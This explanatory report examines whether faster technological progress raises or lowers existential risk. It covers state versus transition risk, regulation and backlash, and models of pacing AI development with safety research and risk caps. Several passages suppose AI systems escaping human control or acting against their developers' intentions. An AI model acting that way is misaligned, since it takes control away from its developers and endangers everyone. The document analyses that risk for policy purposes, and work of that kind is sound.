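# Does faster technological progress make societies safer or provoke regulation? Speed and wealth as safety levers

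## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Economists, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Most of the theory concerns existential risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define as the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The causes usually proposed are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. The historical evidence comes from smaller disasters, such as reactor accidents and harmful drugs, because there are no past human extinctions to study.

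Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the trade-off between technological progress and survival is usually an illusion. The common view is that new technology brings new dangers, so going slower is safer. They find an early form of this view in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, and a recent one in the 2023 call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pause AI development.

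### Four claims about speed

Their case rests on two arguments. The exposure argument is that faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose a society has learned to engineer deadly viruses but cannot yet detect and stop an outbreak quickly. If it develops those defenses in ten years instead of forty, it spends thirty fewer years exposed to that danger.

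The wealth argument is that people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, so faster growth brings that willingness sooner. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner argues that poor people can attend to little beyond their livelihoods, while richer people care more about the environment and risks to life, and invest accordingly. Paying here includes both spending money on services such as pandemic detection and forgoing income when a society bans a profitable but risky way of producing things.

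One of the two rival claims about governments is that fast technological progress outpaces regulation. Lawyers call this the pacing problem, which the law professor Gary Marchant described in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance. Wallach and Marchant, writing in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, expect traditional rulemaking to produce either no regulation or bad regulation that is obsolete almost as soon as it takes effect. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, gives an example from the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with systems for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out afterward and reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years.

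The other claim is that speed provokes regulation. Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that the faster AI spreads through society, the more fear and protest it causes, and that politicians will then crack down and slow it. He compares weaving, where sudden automation was followed by violent uprisings, with farming, where automation came slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other work. Leicht concludes that even those who most want fast progress have an interest in moderating its pace.

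These last two claims can both be true of the same technology at different times. Rules may lag for years and then arrive quickly after an accident or an election. Leicht warns the AI industry of roughly this in *Failing the Future*. He thinks each month of successful stalling makes the eventual policies worse.

### Three questions that debates run together

The debate over faster technological progress involves three separate questions: whether speed changes the danger, whether it changes what governments do, and whether what governments do makes people safer. Answering one doesn't settle the other two, but people arguing about speed often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

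The warning that racing ahead with AI "will only bring a crackdown" is a prediction about governments. It leaves open whether the AI was dangerous, and whether the crackdown would reduce the danger or just move it elsewhere. People who argue that development must slow down because regulators cannot keep up are assuming that timely rules would have worked, which is a separate claim and sometimes false.

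The exposure argument concerns only the danger and, in its simplest form, does not involve government. The wealth argument is much broader, because a lot of the safety that wealth brings comes through rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto in favor of technology might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety.

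So the wealth argument depends on regulation, which many advocates of speed dread. Even if economists have shown that acceleration is safe, it does not follow that governments should step back.

### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over time gives cumulative risk, written X. The chance of survival is e to the power of minus X, where e is about 2.718.

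Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for 20 years. Then X = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. The chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent rather than 20 because a catastrophe in year 15, for example, can happen only if society survived the first 14 years.

X can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a scenario in which AI development at full speed, over a year and a half, carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an X of about 1.39. The 75 percent is a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody can observe the hazard rate of an event that has never happened, and most of the numbers in this literature are also judgments or illustrations.

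A claim that progress makes the world more or less dangerous can refer to the hazard rate or to the total risk over the whole period. The argument about long-run survival depends on the total risk. If progress doubled the hazard rate in the example to 2 percent but ended the danger after five years, X would be 0.1 and survival about 90 percent. Progress would then have halved the total risk, even though it doubled the danger in each year that the danger lasted.

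### State risk, transition risk and broad acceleration

State risk is danger that accumulates while a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which some papers call step risk, comes from each advance to a new level. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids to illustrate state risk, because without a way to deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Nuclear stockpiles pose a similar risk. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of transition risk, since the threat begins when the technology arrives and does not generally depend on how long the arrival takes.

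A technology can carry both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use is a state risk, because every month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. During a complete pause, transition risk stops but state risk continues to accumulate.

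A reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft compared the problem to the puzzle of whether to walk or run through the rain. Running keeps you drier when the rain is falling. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, the reader added, you would hit the same number at any speed and could avoid them only by not going.

Broad acceleration means that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "sector-neutral" acceleration, and their main result concerns it. They point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than any change in the overall pace. Conversely, survival can become less likely if dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones do not. Most disputes over AI concern the speed of one or a few technologies, so a theorem about broad acceleration does not settle them.

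### Backlash, intervention and response lag

Backlash is organized public or political opposition that presses for restrictions on a technology. An intervention is a binding government act that slows, bans or sets conditions on the technology, such as a moratorium, which is a temporary ban on building or using something. Unease in an opinion poll is not yet backlash, and a company's voluntary promise to hold back a product is not an intervention. Either can occur without the other, because protesters often fail and agencies write many rules that the public never demanded.

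The response lag is the time between the event that prompts a demand for rules and the day binding rules apply. If a legislature passes a law one year after an accident but gives companies two more years to comply, the lag is three years, not one. A fast-moving technology can change a great deal in that time.

### Where the arguments came from

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period predates the economic research on it. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) collects the main passages. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1994 of a "time of perils" in the life of a planet, after its inhabitants have gained the power to destroy themselves. In his account, some civilizations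 limit what they may do and survive this period, and others perish.

MacAskill notes that Parfit's written work asserts the claim without argument, and he thinks it quite unlikely that ours is the most influential time. He also points out that a time of perils matters in the way Sagan and Parfit supposed only if it ends, because if the danger stays high indefinitely, there is no long future to protect. This condition carries over to the later economics.

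Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the distinction between state and step risks. Bostrom also noted informally that faster progress could be safer where risk comes from the state a society is in, but he did not make a general case for speed on that basis. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, he thought the state risks of the period before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and largely for that reason did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. The distinction can therefore support either faster or slower progress, depending on how large one thinks each risk is.

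In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which studied the question with a model of economic growth. The paper found that, under moderate assumptions, risk first rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Later papers call this path the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. Faster growth raised the danger at first but improved the odds of surviving in the long run. Catastrophe may be unavoidable, though, if risk grows strongly enough with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

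Readers raised objections at once. One asked whether faster growth only brings the same dangerous inventions sooner. Another worried that rival states may not choose safety as a single sensible planner would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) drew a somewhat different lesson from the same economics, that safety deserves more weight relative to further growth as societies grow richer.

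Philip Trammell, an economist who had mentored the project, joined Aschenbrenner for the later versions. Their 2024 paper separates exposure from wealth and treats transition risk separately, finding that speed has an ambiguous effect on it. Their revised claim, in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), is that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they allow that this rate can be finite, because growth beyond it may add more transition risk than it removes in state risk. This is a good argument against zero growth but a weaker one for growing as fast as possible, and newspaper-length versions tend to omit this distinction.

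### The order of the checks

Judging a claim about speed starts with how the danger accrues. If it builds up over time, faster progress can lower the total risk, provided it leads to a safer state. If each advance brings its own danger, changing when the advance happens may not affect the risk, and what matters is whether to make it and with what precautions.

The exposure argument also depends on how quickly safeguards develop. Some safeguards need years of testing, negotiation or legislation, which faster research does not shorten. If a society depends on these, acceleration brings it to the dangerous level before its protection is ready, and the argument can fail even for a pure state risk. The argument still applies if protective technology speeds up along with everything else.

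We need both a theoretical model and historical evidence to judge whether wealth makes societies safer. If it does, growth would have a second benefit besides shortening exposure to risk. But if rich societies clean up their own rivers and workplaces while neglecting dangers they share with the rest of the world, that benefit will be smallest for the catastrophes the theory is about.

If faster progress leads governments to intervene sooner, a developer who ignores public opinion may end up moving more slowly than a more patient one. If progress outpaces government intervention, people live with the technology for a longer time before there are rules for it.

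The question of whether the interventions help has to come last, because the answer depends on how the danger builds up. A moratorium lowers risk while it lasts if it prevents a reckless experiment, but raises risk if it keeps an old and dangerous technology in use by blocking its replacement. We need that answer before we can say whether provoking a government to act is a drawback of moving fast or one of the ways moving fast makes people safer.

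## Does the danger grow with time spent or with each advance?

The exposure argument is arithmetic, and a small example shows most of it. Suppose a society passes through three levels of technology before it reaches a safe one, and spends 20 years at each. The hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year at the first level, 1 percent at the second and 0.1 percent at the third. The cumulative hazard X is then 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.26, and the chance of survival is about 77 percent. If the society moves twice as fast, it faces each hazard rate for only 10 years, so X falls to 0.13 and the chance of survival rises to about 88 percent.

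Moving faster is more dangerous at first. Between years 10 and 20, the faster society is at the second level, where the hazard rate is five times what the slower society faces in those years. The faster society is safer later, when it has moved on and the slower one is still at the second level.

### Adding up the danger by level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the argument for a continuous scale of technology. Call the level of technology A, the hazard rate at that level h(A), and the speed at which the level rises v. Cumulative risk is then

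X = ∫ h(A) dt

In a short time dt, the level rises by dA = v × dt. So the society spends a time of dA / v on that small stretch of the scale. Putting this in place of dt gives

X = ∫ (h(A) / v) dA

This change of variables adds up the danger level by level instead of year by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed at which the society crosses it, so going faster over any range of levels reduces the danger from that range without changing the danger from other levels. This holds whether the hazard rate is rising or falling there.

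The result assumes that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. This assumption fails if some protection arrives on a fixed schedule, such as a slowly negotiated treaty.

The society also has to keep its gains. If a research boom lifts technology for five years and a slump then returns it to the old path, the society has only spent five years at different levels of technology and has skipped nothing. X rises or falls depending on whether those levels were more dangerous.

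### When catastrophe is certain anyway

All this assumes that X is finite. If the hazard rate never falls below 0.1 percent a year, X grows by at least 0.001 every year without limit, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Jumping ahead by ten years subtracts only a finite amount from X, which remains infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary acceleration either lowers cumulative risk or has no effect on it, because a catastrophe that is already certain cannot become more likely.

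A permanent acceleration can also make it possible to survive indefinitely. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology rises by the same amount every year, the hazard rate in year t is proportional to 1/t. The sum of these rates over all years is infinite, so catastrophe is certain eventually. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard rate is proportional to 1/t², the sum is finite, and there is a chance that catastrophe never happens.

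In the opposite case, stagnation, v is zero, so the society stays at one level forever and its hazard rate never changes. Unless that rate is zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization of the past century. If it kept being sent back, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

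Whether the hazard rate will fall far enough is an empirical question, and the simplest form of the model gives no reason to expect that it will. The evidence is mostly forecasts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses a tournament in which 170 people, about half subject experts and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions, debated long-run dangers. Participants estimated the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100.

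The experts' answers imply a hazard rate of about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.05 percent a year over the following half-century. The exposure argument depends on this kind of decline, from a dangerous period to a safer one. But the superforecasters' answers imply only a slight decline, from about 0.06 to 0.05 percent a year. The experts also expected natural pandemics to become much rarer after 2050, so part of the drop in their estimates may reflect general optimism about medicine, or just the way people answer questions about the distant future.

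### How much a ten-year leap is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner quantify the argument with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. By year 75, which represents the present, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and rising by 2 percent of its value annually. It peaks about 25 years later and then declines, because in their full model a richer society chooses to pay for more safety. The chance of surviving from the present onward is about 65 percent.

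They then let technology jump ahead by ten years overnight. The society skips the danger of those ten years:

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10, which is about 0.011

X falls by 0.011, so the chance of survival is multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011. It rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

A survival chance of 65 percent corresponds to an X of about 0.43, so skipping a decade, an enormous change, removes only about 2.6 percent of the danger ahead. A safety measure that cut the hazard rate by a relative 2.6 percent at every future date, without slowing growth, would do just as much. The fact that the jump reduces danger at all matters more than the amount, since it contradicts the common assumption that a leap forward must be dangerous. The hazard rate does rise at first, by about a fifth on the day of the jump, from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year.

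With the same numbers, the stagnation result depends heavily on the time horizon. A society frozen at 0.1 percent a year has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and would need about 430 years to accumulate an X of 0.43. Over the next few decades, it is safer than the growing society, whose hazard rate is still rising. A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected, roughly, that stagnating could be better than growing through the peak if the danger is low now and the peak is very high, as it might be with advanced AI.

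The objection is right for anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations, but not for those who care about the indefinite future, because the frozen society never becomes safe. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual picture, in which the people most worried about the distant future want to slow down.

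### A pause is not stagnation

Permanent stagnation is fatal in the model, but a one-year pause at 0.1 percent adds only 0.001 to X. The effect of a pause depends on where on the path it falls and how fast progress is afterward.

Gan works this out for AI in the case where safety research achieves nothing. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable from 50 to 7.7 percent lengthens development from 18 months to 30, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points from 75 percent at full speed. This fits the exposure argument, because the developer spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

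A complete 12-month pause at the start instead lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points. The first systems are fairly safe, so waiting adds only 0.028 to X. The developer's stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so when work resumes, the developer moves through the later and far more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which subtracts 0.201 from X. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the system already in use is too dangerous to keep using for that long.

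So even for pure state risk, moving faster through a given level reduces the danger at that level, but speeding up the whole schedule does not always make society safer. The best plan may be to spend more time where the hazard rate is low and less where it is high. However, Gan's result assumes that the pace of advances does not affect how dangerous each one is.

### When each advance is the danger

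Transition risk requires a different formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples are a laboratory doing frontier research on viruses and an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. An experiment nobody runs or a system nobody builds poses no danger, however many years pass.

They let the hazard rate depend on the pace of progress raised to some power. Writing that power as z, and f(A) for how dangerous the advances at level A are:

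hazard rate = f(A) × v^z

The time spent on each stretch of the scale is still dA / v, so the total is

X = ∫ f(A) × v^(z−1) dA

The effect of speed on total danger depends on the pace exponent z. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^z and halves the time each stretch of progress takes, so the danger from that stretch is multiplied by 2^(z−1). The total falls by about 30 percent if z = 0.5, stays the same if z = 1, and doubles if z = 2. State risk is the special case z = 0, in which the pace has no effect on the hazard rate.

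In practice, z describes whether several risky advances are more dangerous together than one after another. If researchers learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer, running ten at once loses those lessons, and z is above 1. It might be below 1 if technologies that arrive together partly protect against each other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate z, but they find that a society that adjusts its safety spending well can benefit from speed at somewhat higher values of z, though the effect of speed remains ambiguous.

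The economist Charles Jones's 2016 model assumes, in effect, that z is 1. Research in the model is like Russian roulette, with each proportional improvement in technology carrying the same chance of disaster however quickly it comes. Suppose each of ten advances carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, whether they take ten years or forty. The useful choice for a society in this model is when to stop. Under common assumptions about how quickly extra income loses its value to people, Jones finds that it should stop at some finite level of technology.

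In 2019, Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention, and some may destroy the civilization that draws them. Drawing faster brings out a destructive ball sooner but doesn't add more of them to the urn, so a society that draws slowly will eventually draw the same ball unless it stops.

Stopping progress for good is the safest course under pure transition risk but fatal under state risk. Slowing down without stopping can be useless under pure transition risk, or even harmful if z is below 1. An argument for "slowing down" that doesn't say whether progress will eventually resume could mean either a temporary slowdown or a permanent stop.

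Even when speed has no effect on X, it changes how long people have before a catastrophe. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, imagines every kind of progress moving ahead by one year. If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, as it might with an asteroid nobody could deflect, people lose a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the much higher standard reached just before the end. But if a dangerous discovery causes the end, that also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the year at today's standard without gaining a later one.

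Ord thinks our uncertainty about which case we are in undermines the usual argument for advancing progress. Ord suggests instead advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Economists often give future welfare less weight than present welfare, which would still favor getting the benefits early. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* quotes Ord calling this an argument from impatience, for having good things sooner even if there are fewer of them.

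### Both kinds of danger at once

Most societies face both kinds. Suppose that at the normal speed, state risk contributes 0.2 to X and transition risk contributes 0.1, and that the pace exponent is 2. Moving at m times the normal speed divides the state risk by m and multiplies the transition risk by m:

X = 0.2/m + 0.1m

| Speed (m) | State risk | Transition risk | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
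| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 74% |
| 1.41 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.283 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 64% |

The safest speed is about 1.4 times normal, where the two contributions are equal. Doubling the speed is exactly as dangerous as not speeding up. Between normal and double speed, the chance of survival varies by little more than one percentage point.

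If state risk instead contributes 0.05 at normal speed and transition risk 0.25, total risk X is still 0.3, the same as in the first society. But the safest speed is now about 0.45 times normal, and slowing to that speed raises survival from 74 to 80 percent. With a pace exponent of 2, a society should speed up if more of its danger is state risk and slow down if more of it is transition risk. If the exponent is 1, transition risk stays the same at any speed and going faster always helps, though by less and less.

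These two societies also show why the later versions of *Existential Risk and Growth* make a different claim. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically decreases the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. By December 2025, they had replaced this with the claim that the safest growth rate is usually positive. They argue that below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. They now direct the argument mainly against economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

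The best rate is positive because the state-risk term in the formula grows without limit as m approaches zero, however small that term is to begin with. The passage that 2PM quotes contains the same conclusion, that even a slight state risk keeps the safest rate above zero.

But a safest rate above zero can still be slower than the current rate. In the second society above, it is less than half the current rate. To conclude that the world should accelerate, we also need to know that it is moving more slowly than the safest rate. Whether it is depends on the split between state and transition risk and on the pace exponent.

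The same consideration weakens the case for an early pause in AI. Citing the January 2026 version of the paper, Gan writes that if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with speed, rapid catching-up after a pause could add danger. The saving of 0.201 in Gan's example does not account for this possible added danger.

### Telling them apart

A danger is state risk if it would continue even if all research stopped tomorrow. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since a war could start in any year without anyone inventing anything. A planned experiment with a new virus is not, because canceling it removes the danger. One can then imagine the same advances arriving in half the time. If the total danger would be about the same, it is transition risk with a pace exponent near 1, and the exponent is higher if haste would make each step more dangerous.

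Many technologies pose a risk that comes first from the advance itself and then grows with time. Building the first version is a transition, but if the result is a recipe for a deadly pathogen that anyone can download, each further year gives someone another chance to use it. Bostrom's urn can mislead readers who picture only balls that explode when drawn, because an invention that gives thousands of people the means of mass destruction may do no harm on the first day. The danger then accumulates for as long as society has no defense against it.

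Enthusiasts for speed tend to treat transition risk as state risk. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, please! on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, supposes that developing AI safely takes ten steps, and reasons that taking them in five years instead of 20 means less total time exposed to the danger. That is correct if the danger comes from living with each half-finished stage. If it comes from taking the steps, going faster doesn't reduce it, because both schedules have ten steps. The essay has a sounder example in early nuclear weapons, which had fewer safety controls than today's, so it was good to get past them quickly.

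People who favor caution tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that a society that stands still is safe. Lewis Anslow has called this a fallacy, and the essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* illustrates it with the movement against nuclear power. The movement's supporters compared nuclear power with an imaginary world that had no dangers of its own. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal, even though they weren't campaigning for it.

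AI carries both kinds of risk, but it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Gan's scenario assumes that they contribute equally to the danger at full speed, and there is no measurement yet to replace that assumption.

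## Do safeguards keep up when progress speeds up?

The exposure argument assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up by the same factor. Vaccine research, safety testing, treaty talks and inspector training would all have to speed up as much as the dangerous technology.

### Protection that follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. The hazard rate in it is the product of two quantities. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and makes the world more dangerous as it advances. Policies and protective tools multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2), which shrinks on a fixed schedule whatever technology does. So

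hazard rate = (1 + t)^(k−2)

and a larger k means faster technological progress. For k below 1, cumulative risk works out to X = 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. At k = 1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually.

| Time t | Hazard rate, k = 0.5 | X so far | Hazard rate, k = 1.5 | X so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
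| 99 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18 |

The hazard rate falls in both societies, but in the faster one it falls too slowly. By t = 3, the faster society has faced as much risk as the slower one ever will. Stagnation is safer than either. With k = 0, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent, because protection keeps improving while technology stays the same. This reverses the earlier result that stagnation is fatal.

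Suppose instead that technology and protection both follow the slower society's path at twice the speed. The hazard rate becomes (1 + 2t)^(−1.5), X falls from 2 to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 13.5 to 37 percent. If protection keeps its original pace and k rises to 1.5, that chance falls to zero.

Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Better software can speed up vaccine design, but it doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for two years.

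### Learning about harms before scaling up

Knowing a technology's harms helps protect people from them, but some of that knowledge comes only with time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that could raise productivity in many industries but might turn out to be harmful. In their model, society learns over time whether the technology is harmful, and the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as years without a disaster make serious harm look less likely.

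They also find that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Companies that do not bear all of the damage adopt too fast.

Some harms, though, appear only when many people use a product, so waiting does not reveal them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain more than others if things go well.

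The regulator could tax the technology, cap its total scale, or limit how much the company adds in each period. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on growth per period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself. The cap restrains a reckless company, while a company that stays below it keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits the rest of society. They also show that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

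In an extension of the model, people use the waiting time to develop safety techniques and institutions, which gets harder as the technology grows. Waiting then both reveals the danger and reduces it. But the model has a single company and a regulator who can enforce the cap, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country.

### Ways to pace AI development

For AI, "pacing" means controlling when companies reach each level of capability. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the group offers the US government four options:

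- a temporary pause, during which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
- a lag, so that companies may use AI to do AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

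The safety research has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes AI more capable. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would have to share the results with its competitors.

The group thinks a well-run risk cap would be best. A fixed share of computing power slows progress mostly at low levels of capability, and the group wants the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research. But a risk cap depends on the assessors' judgment, and companies would press them to find little risk. The example cap is also very loose by ordinary standards. The group notes that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

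### How much safety a lab can buy with its computing power

Gan models what such rules would achieve. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research moves the lab toward more dangerous systems, and better systems speed up the research that follows. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later system:

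hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk, per month) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate. The stock matters because knowledge gained on an early, fairly safe system still protects people from a later, more dangerous one.

In Gan's main scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. With that 5 percent, safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Putting everything into safety research shortens this only to 2.9 months, because of diminishing returns.

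Safeguards improve throughout the 18 months of development, but they fall further and further behind because capability research is much faster. Before counting protection, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month. That is about ten doublings, while safety research halves the rate a little over twice. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

Gan proposes a remedy called "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its systems. It then follows the original 18-month path, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have needed half the total now needs an eighth. The rest goes to safety research until month 30.

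| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | as assumed | 75% | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | as assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with more for customers | as assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan calls the 69 percent the productivity bound. It is the lowest productivity at which, under the policy, the hazard rate never exceeds about 5 percent a month and no milestone arrives more than a year late. Customers get no services for the first 30 months, so the loss of services is total over the first two years and looks small only over five.

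If safety research is much less productive than assumed, no policy can keep both promises. The final system's state risk alone is about 57 times the permitted hazard, so the lab must halve that risk 5.8 times. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, it takes more than 30 months.

Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, restricting AI research to older models would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. This is because the restriction adds time late in development, when the system in use is most dangerous.

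All these numbers are based on judgment rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", along with a guess that a risk cap could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backward to the 8.3 percent a month, so the assumed productivity of safety research comes from the difference between two guesses. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, from surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent.

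A lower starting risk would not change the 57 and 69 percent thresholds, provided the permitted hazard falls in proportion. Evidence about how much protection a month of safety research provides would change Gan's conclusions.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for safer AI. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and very advanced AI might cure aging. Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

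If the launch can be delayed, the best time for it depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Using the same life expectancies, suppose a launch today carries a 50 percent risk. If research cuts that risk by 1 percent each year, it is best to launch at once, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety. If it cuts the risk by 10 percent each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it cuts the risk by two thirds each year, the best wait is about three years. The longest waits are therefore justified when safety progress is moderate, while very slow or very fast progress favors an early launch.

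Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once the decisive system exists, and later to slow. Before then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the system directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then hold it back for some months or a few years.

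These fairly short waits depend on counting ordinary deaths during the delay, about 2.5 percent of people a year. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would instead compare safety progress with the background chance of catastrophe, currently 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. They would find another year of waiting worthwhile if it lowered the risk of the launch by even a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays can be best on that view.

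### Rivals, unused computing power and the need for advanced systems

Opponents of slowing down usually argue that a less careful rival will take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and methods, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. A leading country acting alone can therefore pause for about a year before its rival catches up, which is the basis for Gan's one-year limit.

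Racing may not protect the American lead either. The group points out that American companies cannot yet keep foreign governments from stealing their systems, so China might obtain a dangerous system soon after an American company builds it. Slower progress with better security could even widen that lead.

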